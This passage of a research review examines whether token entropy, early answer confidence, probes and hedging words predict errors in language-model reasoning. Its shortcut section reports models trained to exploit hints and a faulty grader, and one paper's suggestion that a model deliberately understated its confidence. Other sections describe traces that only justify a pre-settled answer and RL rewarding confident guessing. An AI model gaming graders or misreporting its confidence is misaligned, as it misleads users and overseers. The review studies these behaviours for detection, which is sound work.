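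On this evidence, low entropy helps because it happens to pick out numbers, but answer copying may also contribute. Papamichalis and Ruane note that none of the compression work they cite, including this study, removes restated answers. AIME answers are integers, so a program that keeps number tokens will probably keep the answer too. The activations also come from the full trace, so the activations of late tokens can contain the results of steps the program has deleted. Candussio and colleagues conclude that the information in a trace is spread across the whole chain, but this experiment does not fully distinguish that explanation from copying.

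### When should falling entropy mean progress?

Even if one could remove all the harmless variation, so that entropy measured only doubt about the answer, less doubt wouldn't necessarily mean a better chance of being right. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) ask when lower entropy should go with correctness. They use answer entropy, the uncertainty about the final answer given the text so far.

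For each reasoning step k, they define two quantities:

δₖ = answer entropy before step k − answer entropy after it

Δₖ = log( probability of a correct answer after step k / probability before it )

A positive δₖ means that the model has become more certain, and a positive Δₖ means that the correct answer has become more probable. The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption requires that

E[ Δₖ | δₖ > 0 ] ≥ εₖ > 0

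for every step k at which entropy can fall. In words, whenever a step makes the model more certain, the log-probability of the correct answer must rise on average. The average is over questions and generated solutions, so individual steps can still make the model more certain of a wrong answer.

Suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the first is correct. Their entropy is 1.05 nats. A step that changes the probabilities to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 lowers the entropy to 0.39 and gives Δ = log(0.9/0.4) = 0.81. A step that changes them to 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05 lowers the entropy by the same amount, but gives Δ = log(0.05/0.4) = −2.08. A model that takes only these two kinds of step must take the first kind more than 72 percent of the time to satisfy the assumption. The threshold is above one half because the second kind of step lowers the log probability of the correct answer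 by more than the first kind raises it.

The definition of entropy doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds, and Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that the correct answer doesn't necessarily become more likely when entropy falls. They argue that training creates the link between the two. Pretraining rewards predictable text, whether or not it leads to a correct answer. Fine-tuning on correct worked solutions teaches the model that certain steps precede correct answers, and reinforcement learning on correct answers should strengthen this. They expect the link to be weaker or absent in models that have only been pretrained, on problems unlike the training data, and on problems too hard for the model.

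They examined 16 open-weight models on four benchmarks. At regular points in each solution, they sampled 16 completions to estimate the answer entropy and the probability of the correct answer. They then correlated the entropy with the negative log-probability of the correct answer. A positive correlation means that, within a solution, the correct answer tends to become more probable as the entropy falls.

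| Model | Training | GSM8K | MATH (algebra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | pretraining only | −0.30 | −0.62 |
| Gemma 2 9B | fine-tuned | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | pretraining only | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | fine-tuned | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | pretraining only | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | fine-tuned | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled 7B | fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 0.80 | −0.77 |

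Fine-tuned versions usually had higher values than their pretrained counterparts, which fits the theory. On MATH, nine of the 16 models had negative values, meaning that falling entropy was on average a bad sign for those models.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute the MATH results to the problems being too hard for many of the models. This is less convincing for the distilled DeepSeek model, which had the lowest value even though it was trained for reasoning. The experiment limited generation to 600 tokens and counted every output without a readable answer as the same "null" answer. If most completions reached the limit before giving an answer, the null answer would dominate and entropy would be low. Problems where more completions reached the correct answer would then have both higher entropy and a higher probability of the correct answer, which would produce a negative correlation.

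The correlation also partly reflects accuracy. With only two possible answers, entropy falls as the more probable one gains probability, so the correlation is positive when the correct answer's probability is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. A model that is usually right will therefore tend to have a positive correlation even if its steps are no more informative than those of a weaker model. Fine-tuning could raise the correlation simply by making the model more accurate.

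The researchers also fine-tuned a small Gemma model on GSM8K solutions. Its correlation rose from negative to positive during training, so the fine-tuning caused the change, either directly or through its effect on accuracy. When they shuffled the tokens in each partial solution, the correlations for four models fell from 0.52–0.80 to about zero or slightly below, so the number of tokens alone doesn't produce the correlation.

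Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the assumption, because estimating the average gain separately at every step where entropy falls would have taken too much computation. They also don't derive it from any training method. Because the assumption is about the entropy of the answer, it doesn't justify using next-token entropy as a sign of correctness.

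## When is a model wrong without showing uncertainty?

Token-level uncertainty can reveal a mistake only if the model was uncertain when it made the mistake, and often it wasn't. A model may settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning, or continue correctly from a wrong number earlier in the text. Training can also push its probabilities towards 1 whether or not its answer is right. If a model makes the same mistake every time, its repeated answers will agree.

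### Settling on an answer early

If a model is already certain of its answer before the trace begins, the trace may only justify that answer, so low uncertainty at the start is a warning sign. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls this early certainty premature confidence.

They measure it as follows:

1. The model writes a full trace and a final answer.
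2. A program cuts the trace at 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 percent of its length, which gives 11 partial traces.
3. The model answers immediately from each partial trace, several times. Confidence at that point is the share of these answers that match the final answer of the full trace.
4. The program computes the Spearman rank correlation between the 11 confidence values and their positions. A correlation below 0.4 counts as premature confidence, and anything higher counts as progressive.

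Rank correlation ignores how high the values are. If confidence rises steadily from 0.90 to 1.00, the correlation is 1 and the trace counts as progressive, although the model had nearly settled on its answer from the start. An alternative score handles this case better by taking a weighted sum of the confidence at six checkpoints, with weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5. A steady rise from 0 to 1 gives −0.70, while a rise from 0.90 to 1.00 gives −0.07, close to the score of 0 for constant confidence. The two methods agreed on more than 87 percent of traces.

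The labels in this study mark flaws in the reasoning, not wrong final answers. The researchers had o3-mini split each trace into statements and check each one against the question and the earlier statements. It could flag a misreading of the question, ignored evidence, an unsupported claim, an internal contradiction, or a final answer that conflicts with the reasoning. The traces came from two 32-billion-parameter models, one of them a distilled reasoning model.

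| Benchmark | Flaws per trace, premature | Flaws per trace, progressive | Traces with a flaw, premature | Traces with a flaw, progressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 | 40.0% | 16.2% |
| GPQA (science) | 2.78 | 2.50 | 91.5% | 81.9% |
| LSAT (legal reasoning) | 5.84 | 4.36 | about 94% | about 94% |
| MuSR (multi-step stories) | 1.14 | 1.05 | 66.1% | 63.3% |

Gai and colleagues call premature confidence a strong predictor of flaws, but this is clearly true only on CSQA. On the other three benchmarks, most traces contained a flaw, whether premature or progressive. Wrong answers don't fully explain the association. Among correct answers on CSQA, with the cut-off at 0.5, 12.5 percent of premature traces had a flaw, compared with 3.7 percent of progressive ones.

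The flaw labels are also somewhat uncertain. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced o3-mini as the judge, the two agreed 83.8 percent of the time on whether a CSQA trace had any flaw, and some of that agreement would occur by chance because most of these traces have none. One of the paper's examples is doubtful too. The question asks which idea James, who thinks of criminal justice as a computer program, might not like. The model reasons that James would probably favor "control model" and answers "manual". If James would favor "control model", that is a reason to reject it as the answer, but the paper treats "manual" as contradicting the reasoning.

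Early confidence can also mean that the question is easy. In three Qwen3 models tested before any reinforcement learning, premature confidence on chemistry questions increased with model size, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Gai and colleagues conclude that larger models are more prone to it. But larger models also know more answers outright, and this method can't distinguish a model that knows the answer from one that has merely settled on one.

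The clearest case of reasoning that doesn't support the answer comes from Countdown, a puzzle where players combine given numbers to reach a target. During reinforcement learning, one version of a small Qwen model learned to write the final equation with no reasoning. When the researchers told it to explain its thinking, it solved 59 of 100 puzzles, and its explanations contained 169 flaws. A version that normally wrote out its reasoning solved 98, with two flaws in its explanations.

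In another Countdown test, 37.3 percent of premature solutions had a flaw, compared with 11.8 percent of progressive ones. But the test measured confidence as agreement with the correct answer rather than the model's own answer, so a solution that never approaches the correct answer has a flat curve near zero and can also count as premature. It is fairer to compare only correct solutions, where 13.3 percent of premature ones and 6.2 percent of progressive ones had a flaw, although with only 100 puzzles this amounts to a handful of solutions.

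### Shortcuts to the answer

*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures early confidence with less computation. After each step, a program ends the trace, makes the model begin its answer, and computes the entropy of the next token. Low entropy means high confidence. The score is the area under the curve of confidence over the trace, so a model that becomes confident early gets a higher score.

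They test whether this score detects shortcuts, which they create in three ways:

- **Open hint:** The prompt says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain value, which is the correct one.
- **Hidden hint:** In mathematics, the correct answer appears as the question's number. In programming, the solution appears at the start of the prompt without comment. The model learns to use these hints during reinforcement learning.
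- **Faulty grader:** The training program also accepts any multiple of 5 in mathematics, or any answer containing a "2" in programming.

In the hint settings, a solution counts as a shortcut if the model is right with the hint and wrong without it. In the faulty-grader setting, a solution counts as a shortcut if the answer passes only because of the fault. Shortcuts in the hint settings therefore have correct final answers, so checking only the final answer would not detect them.

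The table gives AUROC for detecting shortcuts by Qwen2.5-3B when the area is computed from different measures of confidence.

| Measure of confidence | Maths: open hint | Maths: hidden hint | Maths: faulty grader | Code: open hint | Code: hidden hint | Code: faulty grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the answer's first token | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Agreement among 8 sampled answers | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
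| Model's probability that the answer will pass | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Stated confidence score | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

Entropy and sampling agreement both work fairly well in mathematics, and entropy takes about a tenth of the time. Results are weaker for code, probably because the answers are longer and the first token reveals less about them.

The model's stated confidence is unreliable. Many of the values in the last two rows are below 0.5, which means the model reported lower confidence when it used a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues suggest it deliberately understated its confidence. A simpler explanation is that the model could not solve these questions without help, so low confidence was reasonable given what it had written.

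These AUROCs probably overstate how well the method would work in ordinary use. The researchers kept only difficult mathematics questions, so the test included few cases where a model is confident from the start because it knows the answer. Thoria and colleagues describe committed failures that may sound similar, but they identify them by early next-token uncertainty, which doesn't show whether the answer was already fixed.

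### Errors already in the context

Suppose a customer orders 4 boxes of 12 pencils and then doubles the order. The right answer is 96 pencils. If the text already contains the error "4 × 12 = 49", the step "49 × 2 = 98" is easy to predict because it follows from that error, so an uncertainty score computed from that step would probably look normal.

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) test how models handle errors in earlier steps. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps, replaced one of the earlier answers with a wrong one, and had the models continue from the altered text. Some wrong answers were off by one. Others were ten times too large, used the wrong unit or operator, or confused the percentage removed with the percentage kept (for example, 80 instead of 20 percent).

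The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations, to detect whether the context contained an error. They compared it with six token-level scores, including entropy, margin and log-probability. They also checked whether the probe's output predicted when the error would turn a right final answer into a wrong one. The table gives AUROC for each.

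| Model | Probe: error present | Best token-level score: error present | Probe: error changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.993 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning on | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

When the researchers trained the probe on four types of error and tested it on the fifth, AUROC was still at least 0.916, so the probe didn't just memorise particular problems or types of error. The model therefore contains information about the error, although this information hardly affects the token probabilities. Maximum entropy, one of the token-level scores, had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 for both Llama models. This would happen if it had the same value in every trace, so the result may not be a fair test of that score.

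The evidence that the probe can't predict a wrong answer is weaker than the evidence that it detects errors. Each model was tested on 258 traces, covering 86 problems in three versions each. With reasoning off, the models solved 23 to 31 percent of the unaltered problems, so at most about 27 problems per model could go from right to wrong. An AUROC based on so few cases is imprecise, and a modest association could easily have gone unnoticed.

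Stated confidence was also of little use. When Goel and colleagues asked for a score out of 10, the models almost always gave extreme values. The paper describes the error rates at the two extremes as indistinguishable but doesn't report the rates. With reasoning off, no model hedged in any trace, but the responses were very short (18 tokens on average for Qwen3 4B) and left little room for hedging.

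Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment shows only that a classifier can extract information about the error, although the paper's title suggests that the model knows about the error and doesn't mention it. When they had the model rewrite the altered step, the probe flagged 32 to 39 percent of cases instead of 96 to 100 percent, but accuracy did not improve. The pattern the probe detects may therefore not be what causes the wrong answer. The errors also came from a program, and a model's own mistakes may not leave the same pattern.

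### How training changes the scale

A probability of 0.9 from one model may not mean the same as 0.9 from another, partly because developers trained them differently. Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text, tends to produce calibrated probabilities. If scaling a group of probabilities up or down would fit the text better and so reduce the training loss, training should already have made that correction.

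Suppose answer A is right 60 percent of the time in some context, and answer B is right the other 40 percent. The model's average loss (negative log-probability) is 0.67 if it gives A a probability of 0.60, but 1.85 if it gives A 0.99, because the loss is then very large whenever B is right. Pretraining therefore pushes the model toward 0.60.

Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers has a different optimum. If answer A is right 60 percent of the time and answer B is right the other 40 percent, a model that samples them at those rates is right 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a model that always chooses A is right 60 percent of the time. The reward therefore favors pushing the probability of A towards 1, even though A is still right only 60 percent of the time. Developers often limit this effect by adding a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier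 version.

OpenAI's 2023 plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, are consistent with this. The model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. This evidence is old and concerns single-letter answers, so it may not apply to the long reasoning traces of current models.

Confidence thresholds are hard to transfer to a model whose probabilities are more concentrated. Suppose a calibrated model chooses between two answers, and further training doubles its logits, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0.5. A probability of 0.75 becomes 0.90. A threshold of 0.90 used to accept only answers with at least a 90 percent chance of being correct, but now it also accepts answers with a 75 percent chance. AUROC wouldn't reveal the problem, because it depends only on the order of the answers, which hasn't changed.

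### Comparing models from different families

The scale can differ so much between models that a more accurate one looks less certain. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, compared four models on competition mathematics:

| | Qwen3 0.6B | DeepSeek R1 distilled 1.5B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 4B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 43.8% | 54.7% | 65.7% | 71.8% |
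| Mean log-probability | −0.274 | −0.298 | −0.172 | −0.114 |
| Perplexity | 1.32 | 1.35 | 1.19 | 1.12 |
| Mean entropy (nats) | 0.415 | 0.442 | 0.251 | 0.171 |
| TokenProbe | 0.727 | 0.742 | 0.774 | 0.838 |

The distilled DeepSeek model was 11 points more accurate than the smallest Qwen model, but it had higher entropy and a lower mean log-probability. The same pattern occurred on all four benchmarks. A rule that flagged solutions with a mean entropy above 0.43 would flag the average DeepSeek solution and accept the average solution from the less accurate Qwen model.

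TokenProbe, the paper's own measure, avoids the reversal here. It is the share of tokens in a response whose log-probability is above the response's average. Adding the same constant to every log-probability, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change this share. Zeng and colleagues argue that models from different families differ roughly by such a shift and rescaling. This can only be approximate, because the probabilities at each position must add up to one.

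One reversal among four models shows that absolute scores can fail, but not how often. Normalising within a response doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. Zeng and colleagues report that several related scores also rank the models correctly, but according to their figures two of these do not. The mean distance from the average, in standard deviations, falls from 0.69 to 0.63, rises to 0.68, then falls to 0.52. Skewness, a measure of asymmetry, also changes direction twice.

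Further training can reverse the relationship between confidence and correctness within a single model. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B and 8B on reasoning traces from which a program had deleted many low-probability tokens. Accuracy fell by 33 to 51 percentage points. Before this training, TokenProbe correlated with correctness at about +0.3, so more confident responses were more often right. Afterwards, the correlation was between −0.40 and −0.53.

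The reversal came largely from repetition. On one problem, a fine-tuned model correctly worked out that the proper divisors of 284 add up to 220 and those of 220 add up to 284. It then repeated these two facts until it reached the 8,192-token limit, without giving a final answer. Every token in the second half had an above-average log-probability, since repeated text is easy to predict. Low uncertainty was a bad sign here, but a check for excessive length would have caught the failure.

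This training was unusually damaging, so the reversal is an extreme case. Still, a developer who changes a model's training may need to use labelled solutions from the new version to check the direction of a score as well as its threshold.

### Slips and systematic mistakes

Repeated sampling is more likely to reveal a slip, which appears in only a few of a model's solutions to a question, than a systematic mistake, which appears in most of them. In the football puzzle from the previous section, the model wrote the wrong word, "left", with a probability of 0.773. If each solution's answer depended on that word alone, a majority vote over 15 solutions would be wrong about 99 percent of the time. At a probability of 0.1, the vote would almost always be right.

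Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of one of them, and it gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement showed that the model was guessing. But when they asked it ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time, although there is only one. At least five of those answers must have been the same, so agreement between samples would have given some support to a wrong answer.

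Token probabilities can also be high for wrong answers to factual questions. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), Qwen3-1.7B answered 784 questions with greedy decoding, so none of its errors came from randomly drawing an unlikely token. The geometric mean probability per token was about 0.90 for correct answers and 0.86 for incorrect ones, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. For the five most confident wrong answers, it was about 0.95. Refusals also had high probabilities, because an admission of ignorance can be as predictable as a statement of fact. These were short factual answers, but token probability has the same limitation in a derivation.

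Different kinds of error therefore call for different signals:

| Kind of error | Token-level uncertainty | Sampling agreement | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip on an unlikely token | low log-probability at that token | usually low for the wrong answer | checking the step |
| Guess without knowledge | may be high | low if the guesses vary | looking up the fact |
| Systematic mistake | may be low throughout | high for the wrong answer | another model, or checking the derivation |
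| Wrong number in the context | barely changes | may be high if every sample starts from the same text | a trained probe, or a fresh start |
| Repetitive loop | low | no final answers to compare | length |

Early answer confidence could help detect a systematic mistake if the model settles on its answer before reasoning, but not if it reaches the same wrong conclusion gradually each time. In that case, the confidence curve would look like a sound solution's.

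A second model can reveal a systematic mistake if it doesn't make the same one. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out "DEEPSEEK" letter by letter and correctly counted one D. But Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also miscounted, so agreement between models doesn't prove that an answer is correct either.

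## Do hedging words mark wrong solutions?

Solutions with wrong final answers usually contain slightly more hedges than solutions with right ones, but the difference varies with the model, the subject and the list of words counted as hedges. The location of a hedge also matters, because a model may resolve a doubt later in its reasoning trace, while a doubt in the answer shown to the user remains. The experiments in this section measured errors only in final answers or labels, not in individual steps, so they provide no direct evidence about whether the steps are valid or rigorous.

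### Hedging in reasoning traces

Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025), in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, measured hedging in the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models answered 4,428 mathematics problems from Omni-MATH and 2,088 open-ended questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test covering many subjects. A trace's hedging rate is the share of its sentences that contain at least one expression from a fixed list that includes "might", "probably" and "it seems that".

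| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Correlation of hedging rate with accuracy | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Omni-MATH | 72.5% | −0.24 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Omni-MATH | 69.1% | −0.14 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Humanity's Last Exam | 8.6% | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Humanity's Last Exam | 9.2% | −0.04 | 0.54 |

The last correlation is not statistically significant (p = 0.06). The AUROC column is a conversion from the other two columns:

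d = |r| / √( (1 − r²) · a · (1 − a) )

AUROC ≈ Φ( d/√2 ), where r is the correlation, a is the accuracy and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

Converting the correlations to AUROCs assumes that hedging rates are normally distributed with the same spread in right and wrong traces, which is only roughly true at best. The conversion is useful because a correlation shrinks when nearly all answers are wrong. DeepSeek-R1's correlation is less than half as large on Humanity's Last Exam as on Omni-MATH, but its AUROC falls only from about 0.65 to 0.60. Hedging is a weak signal of correctness in all four cases.

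Problem difficulty could explain much of the negative correlation between hedging and correctness. The median hedging rate was about 10 percent on Omni-MATH and 20 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, so models hedge more on harder questions. Difficulty also varies within Omni-MATH, which ranges from basic arithmetic to advanced algebra and geometry. A model that hedged on every hard problem, including those it solved, would still show a negative correlation.

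*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) controlled for difficulty by generating 100 solutions to each question and comparing right and wrong solutions to the same question. In two distilled reasoning models, wrong solutions contained more hedges ("perhaps", "might") for their length and more of what the paper calls thinking markers ("wait", "alternatively"). Difficulty therefore does not fully explain the link between hedging and wrong solutions.

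It is less clear how well these markers predict errors. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on marker features and reported F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.86 for the two models. F1 combines precision and recall, and like PR-AUC it depends on how common each outcome is. A program that called every solution correct would have an F1 of 2a/(1 + a), where a is the model's accuracy, which is 0.75 at 60 percent accuracy and 0.86 at 76 percent. Without the models' accuracies, the reported scores don't show that the markers helped.

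Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found a similar pattern in individual words. For each model and benchmark, they took every word that occurred in at least 300 traces and compared the accuracy of traces containing it with the average. The words associated with the lowest accuracy included "guess", "stuck", "hard" and "complexity", as well as ordinary hedges such as "likely" and "possibly". Only "so" was associated with above-average accuracy in every case, and that may have been chance. In this data, words of doubt predicted errors better than confident words predicted success.

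### The hedge-to-verify ratio

A trace with many hedges may also contain many checks. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, propose a score that takes both into account:

hedge-to-verify ratio = h / (v + 1), where h is the number of hedges in the trace and v is the number of expressions that announce a check, such as "verify" or "let me check".

A trace with six hedges has a ratio of 2 if it has two checks and a ratio of 1 if it has five. A trace with no hedges has a ratio of zero, however many checks it has. A higher ratio is supposed to mean a higher risk of error.

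The words to count are different for each model, and a program finds them in four steps:

1. Four language models each list 50 words that people use when they are uncertain and 50 that people use when they test an answer. Each model does this five times, and the program keeps the words that most models list most of the time.
2. The program represents the words as embeddings, which place words with similar meanings close together. It discards outliers and keeps the ten most typical words of each kind.
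3. For the model under test, it collects all phrases of one to three words that occur in at least 9 of 90 sample traces.
4. It adds each phrase to the hedge list or the verify list if the phrase is clearly closer in meaning to one group than to the other, and ignores the rest.

This doesn't require any correct answers, although the researchers chose the cut-offs in the fourth step by inspecting each model's results.

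Pandey and colleagues tested the ratio on seven reasoning models and three multiple-choice benchmarks. Of the 5,455 traces, 1,384 (25.4 percent) had no hedges, and 96.1 percent of these ended in the right answer, compared with an estimated 80.5 percent of all traces. The estimate is based on their report that the full method reaches 89.7 percent accuracy on the questions it accepts, 9.2 points above the accuracy without it. The rest of the table is calculated from this estimate.

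| | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 1,330 | 54 | 96.1% |
| At least one hedge | about 3,060 | about 1,010 | about 75% |

So a trace with hedges was still right about three times out of four. Treating any hedge as a sign of error would catch about 95 percent of the wrong traces but also flag about 70 percent of the right ones. The absence of hedges is more informative, since it multiplies the odds of a right answer by about six.

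Some of this effect probably comes from differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast produced 60 percent of the hedge-free traces. About half of their traces had no hedges, compared with 4 percent for Qwen3 4B. If Claude and Grok were also more accurate than average, pooling the data would make hedge-free traces look better than they are within any one model. For both models, the commercial interfaces returned only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out hedges in the full trace. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also returned summaries, had only seven hedge-free traces, and four of those were right.

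Trace length may also contribute, because a short trace has fewer opportunities for a hedge. If hedges occurred at random about once every 500 tokens, 67 percent of 200-token traces would have none, compared with about one in 22,000 traces of 5,000 tokens. Shorter traces are more often right in mathematics and question answering, so a rule that accepts hedge-free traces may partly select short solutions to easy questions.

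The AUROCs avoid the pooling problem because Pandey and colleagues computed them separately for each model and benchmark and then averaged them:

| Score | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 0.75 |
| Confidence that the model states as a percentage | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy over ten samples | 0.74 |
| Trace length | 0.70 |
| Ratio and stated confidence combined | 0.79 |
| Length and stated confidence combined | 0.78 |

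The ratio does better than length alone, but when stated confidence is added to each, its remaining advantage is not statistically significant. Still, this is a good result for a method that needs only one solution and no token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

One of the researchers also examined the 54 hedge-free traces that the benchmarks had marked wrong, and attributed 30 to grading errors, 16 to ambiguous questions and only eight to real mistakes. This would raise their accuracy to 99.4 percent. But the audit didn't cover traces marked right, so it could only raise the figure. Grading errors presumably affected the hedged traces too. Because every question was multiple-choice, some of the right answers may have been lucky guesses.

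### "Wait", "therefore" and "alternatively"

Connectives show a similar pattern. *Oops, Wait* measures the average probability that the model gave each possible word at the start of each paragraph in a trace, rather than counting the words. The table shows some of the differences for two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models.

| First word | Distilled DeepSeek-R1: right traces | Distilled DeepSeek-R1: wrong traces | QwQ: right traces | QwQ: wrong traces |
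|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 15.4% | 25.8% | – | – |
| Alternatively | 3.7% | 9.0% | 7.8% | 17.8% |
| Therefore | 4.1% | 1.6% | 7.6% | 3.6% |
| The | 5.0% | 3.1% | 5.5% | 8.5% |

"Alternatively" is more than twice as probable in wrong traces in both models, and "therefore" is more than twice as probable in right ones. This makes sense if a model that can't find a solution keeps trying new approaches. "The" is harder to explain, since it goes with right answers in one model and wrong answers in the other. That difference probably reflects each model's style.

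The words associated with right and wrong answers were much the same in distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but differed between models trained differently. A word list that works for one model may therefore work for a larger version of it but fail for a model from another developer.

If "wait" and "alternatively" caused errors, removing them should improve accuracy. The researchers prevented each model from writing the words associated with its wrong answers. Average accuracy over three benchmarks fell from 81.0 to 77.3 percent for the distilled DeepSeek model and from 74.7 to 70.1 percent for QwQ. It rose from 70.2 to 71.2 percent for a third model, which was trained to reason on only about 1,000 example traces.

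The two declines suggest that these words are more often a response to difficulty than a cause of failure. However, the words associated with wrong answers also included "if" and "in", and for QwQ "the", so part of the declines could come from making ordinary sentences harder to write.

### Explanations of labels, and differences between subjects

*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) studied short explanations rather than long traces. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, labelled what teachers were doing in transcripts of mathematics lessons, such as restating a student's answer or asking for a reason. The models also explained their labels, producing 30,300 explanations, and the study compared the labels with those of human experts.

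Tentative words ("might", "could") and words about thinking ("think", "realize") were more common in explanations of wrong labels. Causal words such as "because" were more common in explanations of right labels, at 0.18 per 100 words against 0.12. That difference is statistically significant, but if each explanation had 22 words, only about one in 25 explanations of right labels would contain a causal word, compared with one in 38 for wrong labels. Counting causal words would therefore rarely help anyone judge a particular label.

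A classifier that used all the words in an explanation did much better, with 81 percent accuracy and an F1 of 0.83. Much of its success seems to come from the content of the explanations rather than the doubt they express. For example, when the label was "restating", the word "verbatim" was a good sign and "rephrase" was a bad one, because the label requires the teacher to repeat the answer, not rephrase it.

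The subject also matters. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA*, present a training method intended to make a model's confidence match the quality of its explanation. As a side test, they trained a classifier to predict whether answers were right from surface features of the wording in the traces. The AUROCs for three models before any additional training were:

| Model | MathQA (mathematics) | MedQA (medicine) | OpenBookQA (school science) |
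|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

These features describe the wording in general, so the results don't isolate the effect of hedges, but the difference between subjects is large. Xiong and colleagues suggest that answers in medicine and science depend more on knowledge than on anything visible in the text. A model can give the wrong dose of a drug in the same sentence it would have used for the right one. A failed calculation is more likely to leave signs, such as a restart or an impossible intermediate value.

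### Hedging in the answer that the user sees

Most users read only the answer. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hedges in answers signal errors when the model hasn't been asked how confident it is. Five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, answered 142 factual questions with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. Two people coded the answers as hedged ("I think", "might"), assertive ("definitely") or in between, which included plain statements.

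Hedges appeared in 24.7 percent of wrong answers and 11.1 percent of right ones. The other 75.3 percent of wrong answers had no hedge, a share that ranged from 61 percent for Gemma 4 31B to 83 percent for Nemotron 3 Super. Hedging identified wrong answers only slightly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.56. This is close to the value calculated from the two hedge rates, since a yes-or-no signal has an AUROC of ½ + (0.247 − 0.111)/2, or 0.57.

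Each question also had a second version with key information removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and the error rate rose from 39.1 to 52.0 percent. Hedges appeared in 27.3 percent of wrong answers to the incomplete questions and 22.3 percent of wrong answers to the complete ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. The models mentioned that something was missing or stated what they had assumed in only 27 of 471 answers to the incomplete questions.

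These results are consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument that training rewards guessing, although the experiment doesn't test the cause. They show that the absence of hedging is little guarantee that an answer is correct. But the questions were short and factual, so the results may not apply to the final write-up of a long derivation.

### How much should a hedge change one's mind?

The two hedge rates make it possible to calculate how much a hedge should raise the estimated chance of an error. The calculation uses odds, the probability of an error divided by the probability of no error:

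odds of an error, given a hedge = odds before × (hedge rate in wrong answers / hedge rate in right answers)

In the study by Sadi and colleagues, the models hedged in 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their correct ones, a ratio of about 2.2. Over both versions of the questions, about 44 percent of the answers were wrong, so the odds that an answer was wrong were 0.44/0.56, or 0.79. Multiplying these odds by the ratio gives 1.75, or a probability of about 64 percent that a hedged answer is wrong. The study found that 64.0 percent of hedged answers were wrong.

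For an unhedged answer, the ratio is 0.753/0.889, or 0.85. The same calculation gives 40 percent, so the absence of a hedge hardly changes the estimate. The table applies both ratios to other error rates.

| Error rate overall | Error rate with a hedge | Error rate without a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 9% |
| 44% | 64% | 40% |
| 80% | 90% | 77% |

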